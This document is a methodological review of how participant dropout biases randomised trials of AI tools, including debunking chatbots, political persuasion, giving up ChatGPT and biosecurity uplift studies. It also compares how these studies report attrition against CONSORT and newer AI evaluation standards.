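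Counting everyone assigned reverses the sign of the effect. The control arm produced 76 documents with full marks from 194 people (39%), while the treated arm produced 67 from 194 (35%). A manager who wants good documents might reasonably prefer this comparison. The positive result was already doubtful, because the researchers chose to look at full marks after seeing that 68% of documents received them, and their planned comparison of average scores found no significant difference.

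Trimming also can't correct for the timing of the two sessions, since all control pairs worked in the morning and all treated pairs in the afternoon. Farach and colleagues calculate that time of day could explain the whole gap in joint scores only if its effect were about three times the largest in the psychological research they cite. That comparison concerns people's alertness, but some documents could also be missing because people in the afternoon session had a poor video connection or left to go home.

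The experiment also lost survey data. Of the 388 employees, 370 completed the surveys after the tasks, but the researchers could match only 270 of them to their pairs. The analysis of attitudes therefore omits 30% of participants, most of whom had answered the questions. Unmatched responses were about equally common in both arms, which is somewhat reassuring. Better record-keeping could have prevented nearly all of this loss.

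### Two trials at Ireland's central bank

Staff who take part in a trial alongside their normal work may run out of time. In *Assessing Generative AI Value in a Public Sector Context*, Fitzpatrick, Kelly and colleagues (2025) describe two trials they ran at the Central Bank of Ireland, each of which lost about 25% of its participants. They attribute this to holidays, other work commitments and the lack of payment for finishing.

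In one trial, the staff's task was to answer questions about an insurance company's annual report, and in the other it was to find figures in a large insurance dataset. Participants in the AI arms used applications based on OpenAI's GPT-4o.

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Documents task, quality out of 4 | 1.89 | 2.21 |
| Documents task, average time | 50 minutes | 33 minutes |
| Data task, correct answers out of 40 | 36.5 | 32.3 |
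| Data task, average time | 32.5 minutes | 33.5 minutes |

All of these differences are statistically significant except the time on the data task.

Some of the dropout probably happened before it could bias the comparison, because the researchers assigned people to arms only after a baseline test without AI. About 208 people registered, 175 completed at least that test, and 143 appear in the results. If all 175 were assigned, 32 of them (18%) left afterwards. Judging by the published standard errors, 40 people with AI and 36 without it finished the documents task, so there is no sign that one arm lost many more people than the other.

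Dropout of that size could still change the result for quality. If each arm lost 18%, the worst-case bounds on AI's effect run from −0.5 to +1.0 points on the four-point scale, compared with a measured gain of 0.3. The time saving is less sensitive to dropout. Participants were told to take no more than 60 minutes, and if everyone who left would have kept to that limit, AI saved between 3 and 25 minutes on average. If each arm had lost 25%, the bounds would just include zero. These bounds rely on times that participants reported themselves and on a limit that nobody enforced.

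People who finish a task can also leave parts of it blank. On the documents task, people who left answers blank scored about 0.8 points lower than similar people who didn't. Fitzpatrick and colleagues appear to adjust for these gaps in the same model that controls for job and education, which reduces AI's estimated benefit from 0.32 to 0.22 points. But if AI helps people answer every question in time, this adjustment removes part of the benefit the trial was meant to measure.

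The researchers let staff choose which trial to join, accepting some selection because they feared that people given an unwanted task would leave. Staff with data skills chose the data task. AI's poor result there may therefore be a weak guide to its effect on less technical staff, who might have had more to gain. Differences between the two trials could also come from the people, not only the tasks.

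The baseline tests could have shown whether weaker or stronger staff were more likely to leave each arm. But on the data task, 49 of the 67 people who finished had full marks on the baseline test. A test that easy would miss most differences in skill between those who stayed and those who left.

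## How has dropout affected studies of persuasion and well-being?

Studies of whether AI can change people's minds usually consist of one online session, and most lose only a few percent of their participants after assignment. Trials of how AI affects loneliness run for weeks and can lose a fifth or more. Neither kind of study can count dropouts as failures, as the large laboratory trial did, because someone who leaves halfway through a conversation still has an opinion, and someone who stops answering surveys may have become more or less lonely.

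### Why conversations lose people

Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, tested a debunking chatbot in two experiments, run shortly after the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024 and the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. They assigned half of the participants to talk with a chatbot that argued against conspiracy theories about the attack, a quarter to discuss with a chatbot whether cats or dogs make better companions, and a quarter to read a list of 15 facts about the attack. The attrition figures cover 766 people in the Trump experiment and 1,982 in the Kirk experiment, but the main analyses include only those who held a conspiracy belief.

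| | Debunking conversation | Cats-and-dogs conversation | List of facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trump experiment, all dropouts | 32 | 3 | 0 |
| Trump experiment, share of believers lost | 10.2% | 2.3% | 0% |
| Kirk experiment, all dropouts | 28 | 12 | 3 |
| Kirk experiment, share of believers lost | 2.8% | 3.5% | 0.4% |

Both conversations took more effort than reading a list. They required at least five rounds of typing and waiting for a reply, which gave people more chances to lose patience and the software more chances to fail. That could explain the Kirk results, where the two conversations lost similar shares of believers, but not why the debunking conversation lost four times as many as the one about cats and dogs in the Trump experiment. As in *Just the Facts*, some people may have left because they disliked the chatbot contradicting them, which would exaggerate its effect among those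 who stayed.

There is little evidence that people who resist persuasion are more likely to drop out. In the Trump experiment, participants who dropped out resembled those who stayed in their demographics and starting beliefs, but trusted AI slightly more. In *Just the Facts*, Costello and colleagues pooled three experiments and found that debunking worked better on people who trusted AI more, with belief falling about 2 points further for each step up a seven-step trust scale. Judging by trust alone, the people who left the Trump experiment may have been slightly easier to persuade. But the difference in trust was barely significant (p = 0.049) and was one of several comparisons, so it could be due to chance.

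The first experiment in *Just the Facts* compared eight versions of the debunking conversation. The researchers told one group in advance that the AI would try to change their minds, and told another that they would be debating it. Of those who began the conversation, 3.7% of the first group and 3.0% of the second left, compared with 3.5% of people told only that the AI was neutral. Warning people therefore didn't noticeably increase dropout. However, only 21 people left across these three groups, and the rates don't include anyone who quit on reading the warning, before the conversation began.

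*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports attrition of 3.5% to 5.0% in four studies. In two of them, dropout was higher among people who talked to a human expert than among those who talked to an AI or were in the control group, possibly because human partners were slower to reply. Trimming bounds on the AI's advantage over the experts stayed above zero, so if the assumptions behind the bounds hold, the extra dropout in the human arm can't explain that advantage.

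### Setting leavers' beliefs to their starting point

Most persuasion studies measure beliefs both before and after the conversation. This gives researchers a simple way to fill in missing answers, which is to set each leaver's final belief equal to their starting belief. Costello, Rabb and colleagues did this in their main analysis. The method assumes that leavers would not have changed at all, so

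estimated change in an arm = share who stayed × average change among stayers.

When few participants drop out, correcting for dropout barely changes the result. In the second experiment in *Just the Facts*, about 5% of participants left the debunking arm and about 2% left the control conversation. Assuming that their beliefs stayed at their starting values lowered the estimated effect from about 13 points to 12.5. Even this correction may be too large, because five of the 18 people who left the debunking arm did so after a technical failure, and there is no reason to think that they were unusually hard to persuade.

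Researchers often call this method conservative, and it usually is when they want to show that a conversation works. But it isn't conservative if the conversation would have strengthened the beliefs of the people who dropped out. In the Trump experiment, debunking lowered people's belief in their own conspiracy theory by 6.95 points compared with the cats-and-dogs conversation. Of the 235 believers in the debunking arm, 24 dropped out, and they would have had to become 68 points more convinced, on average, to cancel the effect. That is impossible if they resembled the other participants, whose belief could rise only about 20 points before reaching the top of the 100-point scale.

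The comparison with the list of facts is less secure. The estimated advantage of debunking was 5.6 points (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 9.7). The interval would have reached zero if the 24 participants who left had become about 15 points more convinced. Such a strong backlash seems unlikely, but it was possible on the scale used.

Setting leavers to their starting attitudes can also create a false effect when attitudes change in both arms. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* tested whether a warning makes people harder to persuade. In its second experiment, 7.9% of people left without a warning and 11.6% left after a specific warning. If the AI would have shifted everyone by 8 points with or without the warning, this method would give average shifts of 7.4 points without it and 7.1 with it. The warning would appear to offer a little protection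 only because more people left after seeing it.

Whether an error towards zero is cautious also depends on the purpose of the study. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) wanted to know how persuasive AI could become, partly because of its potential for political manipulation. They checked their results by assuming that participants who dropped out had kept their starting attitudes. This makes the AI look less persuasive, which is cautious when testing whether AI can persuade people at all, but not when assessing risk. Here, the average persuasive conversation moved attitudes by 9.4 points and no more than 3.5% of participants dropped out during the conversations in any experiment, so the method would lower the estimate by only about 0.3 points.

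Like any single best guess, the method also makes the result look more precise than it is.

### Which debunking effects survived trimming

Costello, Rabb and colleagues also calculated trimming bounds, which don't require assuming that participants who dropped out would have stayed the same. These are the five effects from the Trump experiment that were significant in the main analysis. Negative numbers mean less belief after debunking.

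| Belief | Compared with | Trimming bounds | Range after allowing for chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own conspiracy theory | Cats and dogs | −12.0 to −7.5 | −16.6 to −2.8 |
| There was a cover-up | Cats and dogs | −14.6 to −7.3 | −20.6 to −1.2 |
| There were hidden factors | Cats and dogs | −13.3 to −6.3 | −19.7 to −0.03 |
| Own conspiracy theory | List of facts | −9.0 to −1.8 | −13.9 to +3.5 |
| There were hidden factors | List of facts | −13.4 to −4.4 | −19.6 to +2.3 |

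All five pairs of bounds exclude zero, but the bounds for the two comparisons with the list of facts include it once the calculation allows for chance. Only 96 believers read the list, so those comparisons were imprecise even before trimming. They matter because they test whether arguing with a chatbot does more than reading the facts. The Kirk experiment, which had more participants and less dropout, provides stronger evidence. All seven of its significant effects still differed from zero after trimming, even allowing for chance, including three in which debunking reduced conspiracy beliefs more than the list did.

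Trimming bounds leave out anyone who would quit whenever a chatbot contradicts them. Worst-case bounds include these people. A rough calculation from the published averages puts the effect on belief in people's own theories at −17 to −4 points in the Trump experiment and −11 to −4 in the Kirk experiment, both relative to the cats-and-dogs condition. These ranges don't allow for chance. Even the most unfavourable answers from the people who left would not have erased either effect, because few left and the believers started so near the top of the scale that they could not have become much more convinced.

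### When small losses matter

Even low attrition can matter when the measured effect is small. Hackenburg and colleagues ran three experiments with 76,977 people in the UK and lost between 1.7% and 3.5% of participants after assignment, with some signs that the rate varied between conditions. Dropout may have been low partly because participants needed only two exchanges with the AI to earn their fee. People who got bored could end the conversation and still answer the final questions, so they remained in the data but had received less of the treatment.

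Dropout on this scale can't explain an average effect of 9.4 points, but it matters more for the smaller effect of tailoring arguments to the individual, which added 0.43 points (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64). If 3% of the people who received untailored arguments left, and they would have moved 14 points more than those who stayed, dropout alone would create a false gain of about 0.4 points, assuming the leavers in the tailored group resembled the stayers. Nothing suggests that this happened, and the main results hardly changed when the researchers filled in starting attitudes. However, a sample large enough to detect such a small effect doesn't prevent dropout from creating a bias of the same size.

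The AI literacy study shows a more common difficulty, a difference in attrition between arms that was close to significant. Everyone in its second experiment talked to an AI that tried to change their political views, and the arms differed only in what participants read beforehand. Attrition was 7.9% with no warning, 10.3% with a general warning that AI can manipulate people, and 11.6% with a specific warning that also disclosed which side the AI would argue for. The p-value for the difference between the specific warning and no warning was 0.064.

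As a robustness check, the researchers dropped the specific-warning arm and combined the rest with their first experiment. The estimated reduction in persuasion barely changed, from 48.1% to 45.9%. This is only partly reassuring, because the general-warning arm also lost more people than the control arm, and the check doesn't correct for that difference.

The second experiment is weak evidence on its own. The general warning reduced attitude change by 3.2 points and the specific one by 3.5, and both confidence intervals ended almost exactly at zero. If attitude changes follow a bell curve with the spread those intervals imply, trimming bounds would be about 1.7 to 4.8 points for the general warning and 1.3 to 5.7 for the specific one. Allowing for sampling error would extend both ranges past zero. The first experiment is stronger evidence. It lost only about 1% of each arm and found a reduction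 of 1.8 points (0.7 to 2.9).

Dropout in the second experiment could also have made the warnings look less protective than they were. If the warnings drove away wary people who would have resisted the AI anyway, the people left in the warned arms would have been easier to persuade than those in the control arm.

Dropout can be substantial even in single-session studies. *The AI's Poker Face* (2026) tested persuasion in spoken conversations with an AI. Of the 870 people who passed the first attention check, 186 (21.3%) did not finish. After others were excluded, for reasons such as withdrawing their submission or never speaking to the AI, 616 people remained in the analysis, a total loss of 29.2%.

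The researchers found no significant difference in attrition between the four arms (p = 0.064) and concluded that it was largely random and mostly caused by technical problems. But a p-value just above 0.05 does not show that the rates were similar. If the arms were about equal in size, this result implies a gap of roughly 10 percentage points between the arms with the highest and lowest attrition. That is about twice the What Works Clearinghouse's cautious limit for a study with this much attrition. The bias could still be small if faulty microphones caused most of the dropout, since microphone faults probably have little to do with people's opinions.

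### Coming back weeks later

Persuasion matters more if it lasts, so some researchers survey participants again after a few weeks. Far more people are missing by then. These are the losses among believers in the two debunking experiments:

| | Missing at the end of the session | Missing at follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Trump experiment, follow-up after two months | 5.8% | 41.6% |
| Kirk experiment, follow-up after one month | 2.4% | 16.3% |

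The Trump follow-up took place after a second attempt on Trump's life. People from the debunking arm had about half the odds of believing that only a powerful few would ever learn the truth about the second attempt (odds ratio 0.52). Return rates were nearly identical, at 58.7% after debunking and 58.1% in the two control arms combined.

But the people who returned may have differed from those who didn't. Debunking had immediately lowered belief by 9.1 points among those who later returned, but by only 4.6 points among the rest. The gap could be due to chance (p = 0.135), but it is also consistent with people being keener to return if the chatbot had persuaded them. Trimming bounds don't address this problem, because return rates were nearly equal and almost nothing would be trimmed. Worst-case bounds would be 83 percentage points wide for a yes/no belief.

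Researchers have an advantage at a delayed follow-up because they know how nearly everyone responded at the end of the first session. Costello, Rabb and colleagues used those responses, along with starting beliefs and demographics, to give more weight to returning participants who resembled the missing ones. The odds ratio barely changed, from 0.52 to 0.55. This makes the result more credible, although weighting can't correct for anything that happened in the two months between the surveys. None of the 27 believers who quit during the first session came back, so there were no early quitters to give more weight to.

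The Kirk follow-up had less attrition but a weaker result. People from the debunking arm scored 3.3 points lower on a general measure of conspiracy beliefs (p = 0.044). After the same kind of weighting, the difference fell to 2.3 points and was no longer significant (p = 0.16). Trimming bounds on the difference ran from −5.7 to −1.1, or from −9.7 to +3.0 after allowing for chance. The follow-up also found no effect on conspiracy beliefs about a recent shooting at a church. The evidence that debunking makes people more sceptical of *other* conspiracy theories therefore depends heavily on who returned for the follow-up, but the evidence for the immediate effect does not.

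The researchers could not set missing answers to their starting values in the Kirk follow-up because they had not measured those beliefs at the start. Even where it is possible, the method is much less useful after a delay, when more participants are missing. Assuming that dropouts did not change reduces the effect found among stayers by 5% if 5% of an arm is missing, and by 40% if 40% is missing. With 40% missing, the estimate depends as much on that assumption as on the effect of the conversation.

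Hackenburg and colleagues followed up participants in their first experiment after one month. They found that 36% to 42% of the immediate effect of a conversation with OpenAI's GPT-4o remained, depending on which of two conversations they examined. They calculated this using only people who had answered both surveys.

Calculating the immediate effect only from participants who return for the follow-up prevents an error in estimating how much of the effect lasted. Suppose a conversation moves half of the participants by 16 points and half by 4, an average of 10, and everyone keeps 40% of their change. If only the people who moved most return, their average change at follow-up is 6.4 points. Dividing this by the original average of 10 would suggest that 64% of the effect had lasted. Dividing it by the returners' own immediate change of 16 gives the correct 40%. This result describes only the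 people who returned, though, and those who didn't may have kept more or less of their change.

### Two weeks without ChatGPT

In Zhao and colleagues' trial of giving up AI assistants, dropout threatens the main conclusion as well as the follow-up. The treatment arm had to stop using AI for 14 days. The control arm had to stop for one day, partly to keep dropout similar between the arms, but 85.9% of the two-week arm and 74.3% of the one-day arm completed the closing survey. That 11.6-point difference exceeds even the What Works Clearinghouse's optimistic limit, which is 10 points when a fifth of participants are missing.

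People probably left the two arms for different reasons. Anyone in the two-week arm who used ChatGPT lost an $80 bonus and had less reason to finish, so the people who left that arm may have been those who found it hardest to go without AI. Participants in the one-day arm finished the difficult part almost immediately, and could earn only the survey payments by staying for the remaining weeks.

Among participants who completed the closing survey, compliance was 81.4% in the two-week arm and 91.6% in the one-day arm. Among everyone assigned, 70% of the two-week arm and 68% of the one-day arm both complied and completed the survey. Some who dropped out may have complied until they left, so true compliance among everyone assigned could have been higher.

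The trial found that two weeks without AI reduced loneliness by 0.10 standard deviations (p = 0.03). The main analysis assumed that answers were missing at random. Weighting the people who stayed gave similar results, but neither method would correct for people who quit because they had started to feel lonelier.

Trimming bounds would remove about 36 of the 263 people who completed the closing survey in the two-week arm:

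(0.859 − 0.743) ÷ 0.859 = 13.6%, and 13.6% of 263 is about 36.

If changes in loneliness are normally distributed, with the spread implied by the published p-value, the effect could be anywhere from roughly −0.23 to +0.03 standard deviations, even before allowing for chance. The data would be consistent with no reduction in loneliness or with one twice as large as reported. The range would be wider if the longer period without AI caused some people to drop out.

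Setting leavers' loneliness to its starting level could exaggerate the benefit of giving up AI. If everyone became 0.2 standard deviations less lonely over the two weeks, regardless of arm, this method would show a smaller improvement in the one-day arm because more people left it. The difference would create a false benefit of about 0.02 standard deviations from giving up AI, almost a quarter of the reported effect.

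Two weeks after the trial ended, the difference in loneliness was larger, at 0.16 standard deviations (p = 0.016). By then, 76% of the two-week arm and 66% of the one-day arm were still answering. The benefit may have grown, or the difference may have widened because the group answering had changed. Comparing the two surveys among people who answered both, as Hackenburg and colleagues did, would help to separate these explanations. The same rough calculation gives trimming bounds of about −0.35 to +0.02 for the later effect.

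The loneliness result is much easier to overturn than the debunking result. The immediate effect in the Trump experiment would disappear only if the people who left the debunking arm had become more convinced by almost four standard deviations. The reduction in loneliness would disappear if the people who left the one-day arm had fared about 0.4 standard deviations better than those who stayed in it, assuming that leavers in the two-week arm resembled its stayers. A difference that large is quite possible if the people who stopped answering were busy seeing friends.

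## How well do published AI studies handle attrition?

Outsiders can check a trial for attrition bias only if the researchers publish enough numbers. For a yes/no outcome, worst-case bounds require three figures from each arm: the number of people assigned, the number with known outcomes, and the number of successes among those. The large laboratory trial reports all three. For an outcome on a scale, exact trimming bounds require every individual score. Those scores were not available for the trial of giving up ChatGPT, so the bounds on loneliness had to rest on an assumed bell curve.

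Medicine has had a standard for reporting dropout since 1996. The standards for AI studies are much newer and give dropout less attention.

### What medical researchers should report

The medical standard is CONSORT (Consolidated Standards of Reporting Trials), a checklist that many journals endorse. Hopewell, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *CONSORT 2025 statement*, list 30 items that any report of a randomised trial should include, along with a diagram showing how many people reached each stage. These parts of the checklist bear most directly on attrition and non-compliance:

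| Item | What researchers should report |
|---|---|
| 21b (new) | Who is in each analysis, and in which group |
| 21c (new) | How they handled missing data |
| 22a | For each group, how many people they assigned, how many received the intended treatment, and how many are in the main analysis |
| 22b | For each group, losses and exclusions after randomisation, with reasons |
| 24a (new) | What treatment participants actually got, including how well they adhered to it |
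| 26 (revised) | For each outcome and group, how many people are in the analysis and how many have data |

The two numbers in item 26, people analyzed and people with a final score, differ when researchers fill in missing results. If an analysis covers 100 people and only 80 have a final score, researchers used a model or a rule to fill in a fifth of the outcomes. For yes/no outcomes, researchers should also report the absolute difference and the ratio. Having both is especially useful when a trial counts people who quit as failures.

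The companion guide, *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, says researchers should separate people they lost from people they excluded. The researchers in the Taipei AI tutor trial combined the two when they compared the arms. The guide also recommends that researchers justify their assumption about why data are missing, compare people with and without outcome data, and summarise their sensitivity analyses in the main paper.

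The guide discourages testing whether the arms differ at baseline, because after proper randomisation any difference is due to chance. AI researchers could misapply this advice to the participants who remain after attrition, whose baseline differences may not be due to chance. Ghanem and colleagues' tests for differences that appear after people leave therefore remain useful.

The guide also notes severe criticism of "last observation carried forward", which replaces a missing final result with the person's last known one. Persuasion researchers use a version of this method when they treat participants who drop out as still holding the beliefs they started with. The method is less risky there because beliefs have less time to change during a short conversation than a patient's health does during a year of treatment.

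CONSORT is a reporting checklist, so a trial could satisfy every item and still be badly biased. Journals that endorse it do seem to report trials better. Hopewell and colleagues cite a review of evaluations covering 16,604 trials, in which endorsing journals published more complete reports on 25 of 27 items, though this doesn't prove that the checklist was the cause.

CONSORT-AI, from 2020, adds 14 items for medical trials of AI systems. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* summarises them as covering the algorithm's version, the origin of its training data, how developers handle updates, and how people interact with the system. Such details could help explain dropout, for instance if an update made a chatbot refuse more requests halfway through a trial. But researchers still depend on the main CONSORT checklist to count and analyse missing participants.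 CONSORT-AI extended the checklist used before the 2025 revision, and that older version had no separate items on who is in each analysis or how researchers handled missing data.

### Standards written for AI studies

*Principles and Guidelines* itself sets out 33 guidelines for trials that measure AI's effect on people. None is devoted to attrition, but several mention it or deal with non-compliance. Researchers should:

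- publish a "CONSORT-style participant flow diagram"
- "report all exclusions with counts and reasons", and repeat the analysis with and without the excluded people
- track "attrition by condition" during the trial, with thresholds set in advance for pausing it
- "conduct exit interviews" with people who withdraw, and compare the patterns between arms
- "monitor for differential dropout as harm signal"
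- log AI use, analyse everyone as assigned, and estimate the complier average effect as a check
- test whether the results depend on "missing data handling", which is one entry in a long list of robustness checks.

This is good advice on noticing dropout, but it gives little help with analysing the data when people drop out. The guidelines don't explain how to compare participants by assigned group when some outcomes are missing, and they don't mention bounds or tipping-point analysis. They set a strict threshold of p < 0.005 for new claims about AI's effects, which protects against chance findings but not against bias from attrition.

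The document's example of differential dropout also gets the direction of the bias wrong. If struggling participants leave the control arm, the more skilled people who remain would make AI look less helpful, as in the first section's invented trial, but the document describes them as inflating AI's apparent effect. A biosecurity assessor who trusted the example would think that a trial had overestimated the danger when it had underestimated it.

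*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for the reports that AI companies publish about their models' dangerous capabilities. Its 28 criteria apply only to chemistry and biology benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks for the AI itself, so a company could satisfy all of them without disclosing how many people left its uplift trial. An appendix gives preliminary guidance on human uplift studies. It recommends reporting how researchers tried to prevent non-compliance and contamination between arms, but has no item on dropout. It does refer researchers to CONSORT and to ICH's statistical principles, and mentions that the latter cover missing data.

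Attrition is also absent from the nine main challenges that Paskov and colleagues drew from their interviews, which include choosing a control condition, recruiting suitable people, and dealing with models that change during a study. The interviewers asked how many participants each trial had at the beginning and end, and they had a category for comments about retaining the sample, but the published results include no dropout figures. Paskov and colleagues write that researchers can partly correct for attrition by reweighting the data, and that some teams accept a smaller or less representative sample to improve retention.

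The interviewers asked the researchers to concentrate on problems specific to AI, and attrition is a problem in almost every long trial, so their answers don't show that they considered it unimportant. But if each new AI standard concentrates on what is new about AI, researchers without training in clinical trials may never learn how to handle missing outcomes.

### How the main trials compare

The table below covers eight of the trials and experiments from earlier sections. Where the researchers didn't state an assumption about missing outcomes, the table gives the one their method or argument implies.

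| Study | Losses by arm | Reasons for losses | Main analysis covers | Assumption about missing outcomes | Checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues | Yes | Partly | Everyone assigned | People who left would not have succeeded | Regular attenders only; censored completion times |
| METR's first programming trial | Partly | Yes, for tasks dropped on purpose | Finished tasks | Missing tasks resemble finished ones with the same predicted time | Only developers who left no task unfinished; extreme review times |
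| METR's second programming trial | No | Yes, from developers' comments | Finished tasks | Missing tasks would have shown more benefit | Developers' accounts of what they held back |
| Gap office experiment | Yes | Partly | Submitted documents | Missing documents would not change the comparison | Trimming bounds |
| Taipei AI tutor trial | Yes | Partly | 770 of 1,047 students | Similar exclusion rates mean little bias | Final-year students included |
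| Debunking experiment after the Trump shooting | Yes | Mostly unknown | All believers assigned | Leavers' beliefs did not change | Trimming bounds |
| Political persuasion experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues | Some evidence of differences | Mostly unknown | People who gave final answers | Leavers resemble stayers | Leavers' attitudes set to their starting point |
| Trial of giving up ChatGPT | Yes | Mostly unknown | Everyone assigned | Missing at random | Weighting |

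Most of these studies report how many people each arm lost but give much less detail about the reasons. CONSORT calls for both, because a software fault and an annoying chatbot could cause the same number of dropouts but bias the result very differently.

An analysis's label doesn't reliably show who was included. The Gap and Taipei studies both call their main comparisons intention-to-treat, but neither comparison meets CONSORT's definition, because both leave out some of the participants who were assigned to a group. Only three of the eight main analyses include everyone assigned, and in two of those the researchers had to fill in or model missing outcomes.

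The thoroughness of a study's attrition checks doesn't match how vulnerable its result is to attrition. The immediate debunking effect would survive even worst-case assumptions about missing outcomes, and the study also reports trimming bounds. The reduction in loneliness from giving up ChatGPT is much easier to overturn, but the main analysis and the only check both assume that outcomes are missing at random.

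The Gap researchers couldn't match some of their surveys to participants' pairs. One of the 33 AI guidelines is to give each person a single ID across all datasets and test the matching in a pilot. Following it would probably have saved most of those surveys.

These eight studies are not a representative sample, and they may make the field look better than it is. The table leaves out the studies by Zhang and colleagues and by the Central Bank of Ireland because studies with few published details about dropout are hard to include.

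### Does medicine do better?

Medical trials often fall short of CONSORT too. Wu, Jacques and Walters (2025), in *How is missing data handled in cluster randomized controlled trials?*, reviewed 110 publicly funded British trials that randomised whole groups, such as clinics or schools. Fifty (45%) neither reported nor dealt with missing data on the main outcome. The reports date from 1997 to 2024, so some are much older than current standards.

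*CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* calls the reporting of missing data in medicine "poor" and notes that many trials lack outcomes for more than 10% of patients. *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guide to writing trial protocols, says that the usual methods for handling missing data, including analysing only the people who stayed, rest on "unverifiable assumptions".

Even leading journals seldom publish the more demanding checks. *A review of the use of controlled multiple imputation* examined trials in *The Lancet* and the *New England Journal of Medicine* that had used multiple imputation, and found only 16 cases of controlled imputation, a group of methods that includes delta adjustment. The reviewers expected other journals to do worse, because these two review statistics in detail. The review didn't count other kinds of sensitivity analysis, so it doesn't show how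 many trials had no check at all.

The better AI studies do well by these standards, although medicine's failings don't reduce the bias in AI trials. The Gap and debunking experiments, for example, use trimming bounds, which go further than leaving missing participants out of the analysis.

There doesn't seem to be a comparable review of how uplift studies report attrition, and until recently there were few studies to review. Paskov and colleagues searched for trials published between January 2023 and June 2025 and found 106 candidates. Only 10 met their criteria, which included comparing people with and without access to a language model. Their narrow search terms will have missed some trials, and they were looking for researchers to interview rather than grading the papers.

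### Studies that outsiders can't check

Some uplift studies never become public. Of the 16 that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their interviewees, nine had been published, four were under review, and three were unlikely to be published because of security or commercial concerns. The share of unpublished studies may be higher in the field as a whole, since only one interviewee worked for an AI company.

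Published studies don't always include the details readers need to judge attrition. One interviewee complained that the reports companies release with new models often omit whether participants had a day or a week, and whether they took a multiple-choice exam or planned something complex. Without knowing how long a study lasted, readers can't estimate how much dropout to expect. Paskov and colleagues cite Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 as one that omitted important details because of safety concerns. Those details concern evidence that affected a decision about safeguards.

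Some secrecy is reasonable. McCaslin and colleagues warn that details of a dangerous-capability test could help malicious users misuse AI, or draw their attention to a promising method. They recommend that companies leave sensitive details out of public reports, share them with an independent body such as a government AI security institute, and publish a statement from that body. Paskov and colleagues' interviewees suggested a similar system, in which different readers get different levels of detail.

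These reasons rarely justify withholding basic dropout figures. Knowing how many people left each arm, and whether they left because of illness, boredom or another job, wouldn't help anyone make a pathogen. Hong and colleagues published such counts for a trial that modelled the production of a virus. More detailed figures could be sensitive if they showed which laboratory step most novices fail at, or which one a chatbot helps them get past. In that case, researchers could publish the totals for each arm and give the breakdown by step to the independent body.

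Unpublished studies can also bias the evidence, much as missing participants bias a trial. Suppose ten companies run similar trials, five find that AI raises success rates by 20 points, and five find no effect. If companies withhold four of the first group for security reasons, the six published trials show an average gain of 3.3 points instead of 10. Companies might also prefer to publish reassuring results, which would lower the average too. Outsiders can't tell how large this bias is because there is no public list of the trials companies have begun.

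## How can studies lose fewer participants and less information?

Researchers can design trials so that fewer people leave, and they can keep collecting outcomes from many of those who do. Most of these methods cost money, and some narrow the range of people or tasks the result applies to.

### A trial period before randomisation

People who leave before randomisation can't make the arms differ, so researchers can start with a trial period, or *run-in*, and randomise only the people who finish it.

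In the first section's invented trial, the control arm lost 30 weak novices and the AI arm lost 10, so a chatbot with no effect appeared to lower success by 6 points. Suppose all 200 people first spend two weeks in the laboratory without AI, and the 60 who would quit without a chatbot do so then. The researchers randomise the other 140 and nobody else leaves. Both arms then have a success rate of 48.6%, so the trial correctly finds no effect.

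The run-in before randomisation should resemble the arm that people are more likely to leave. If that is the arm without a chatbot, a run-in with one won't screen out the people who would quit when they lose it. Hong and colleagues gave everyone four hours of AI training before randomisation, which can even out people's skill with chatbots but doesn't show who would put up with eight weeks without one.

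In the example, the researchers pay 60 people for two weeks and get no results from them. The remaining participants are also more persistent than the original group, so the trial can no longer show that a chatbot keeps discouraged novices working. That loss is serious for a university deciding whether to buy chatbots but less serious for a misuse assessment.

A simpler filter is to ask people which group they would prefer. *Participant recruitment and retention in randomised controlled trials of melanoma surveillance* describes trials in which researchers confirmed before assignment that people had no preference for either treatment. In an AI trial, screening this way could exclude most keen AI users.

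### Pay, promises and the length of the task

Hourly pay gives people a reason to come to each session, and those who leave keep what they have earned. A completion bonus gives them more reason to stay as the end approaches, but it may seem too distant to motivate a novice whose cells die in week 2. If the bonus depends on success, people who fall too far behind, who are probably the weaker participants, have less reason to continue. Paying the bonus for taking the final test, whatever the score, avoids this problem.

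Researchers can also promise control participants access to AI after the trial, just as several of the melanoma trials gave their control groups delayed access to the treatment. The promise may make them less disappointed, but it rules out a long-term comparison because both groups will eventually have had AI. It will also matter little to people who already have a chatbot on their phones. A biosecurity trial could promise a subscription to an ordinary chatbot, but not to the versions Hong and colleagues used, which had no safety classifiers to block dangerous requests.

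Shorter studies give participants less time to drop out. They also allow less time for control participants to learn techniques from the AI arm, or for a company to change its model during the trial. But a two-hour exercise can't show whether someone could learn to grow cells over several weeks.

Giving both arms equally long tasks helps when people leave because they are tired or bored. The debunking experiments did this by having some controls chat about cats and dogs. The filler task costs money and takes up participants' time, and it doesn't prevent people from leaving because they dislike what the chatbot tells them. It also changes the question being tested, since comparing debunking with a filler conversation can't show whether it works better than a list of facts.

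### What keeps people in trials

The main evidence comes from medicine, where researchers have randomly assigned retention methods to people already in trials. Cochrane's *Strategies that might help to encourage people to continue to participate* (2021) reviewed 81 such studies and found high-certainty evidence for none of its 52 comparisons.

Paying participants is one of the better-supported ways to retain them. In *Update to Trial Forge Guidance 2*, Gkekas, Parker and colleagues (2026) report a risk ratio of 1.20 for monetary incentives compared with none (95% confidence interval 1.06 to 1.36), based on three studies, which means that people offered money were 20% more likely to stay. They estimate that paying people would retain about 137 more of every 1,000, assuming that between 50% and 80% would have stayed anyway. The relative gain would have to be smaller in a trial like the large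 laboratory one, where 84% of participants met the attendance rule, because a 20% increase would take retention above 100%.

Rewriting the information that participants receive had no clear benefit (risk ratio 0.96, interval 0.85 to 1.09). Even moderately certain findings can change. Cochrane's retention review found moderate-certainty evidence that giving people a pen at recruitment helped keep them in the trial, but the newer *Strategies to improve recruitment to randomised trials* found that pens with the trial's branding made little or no difference.

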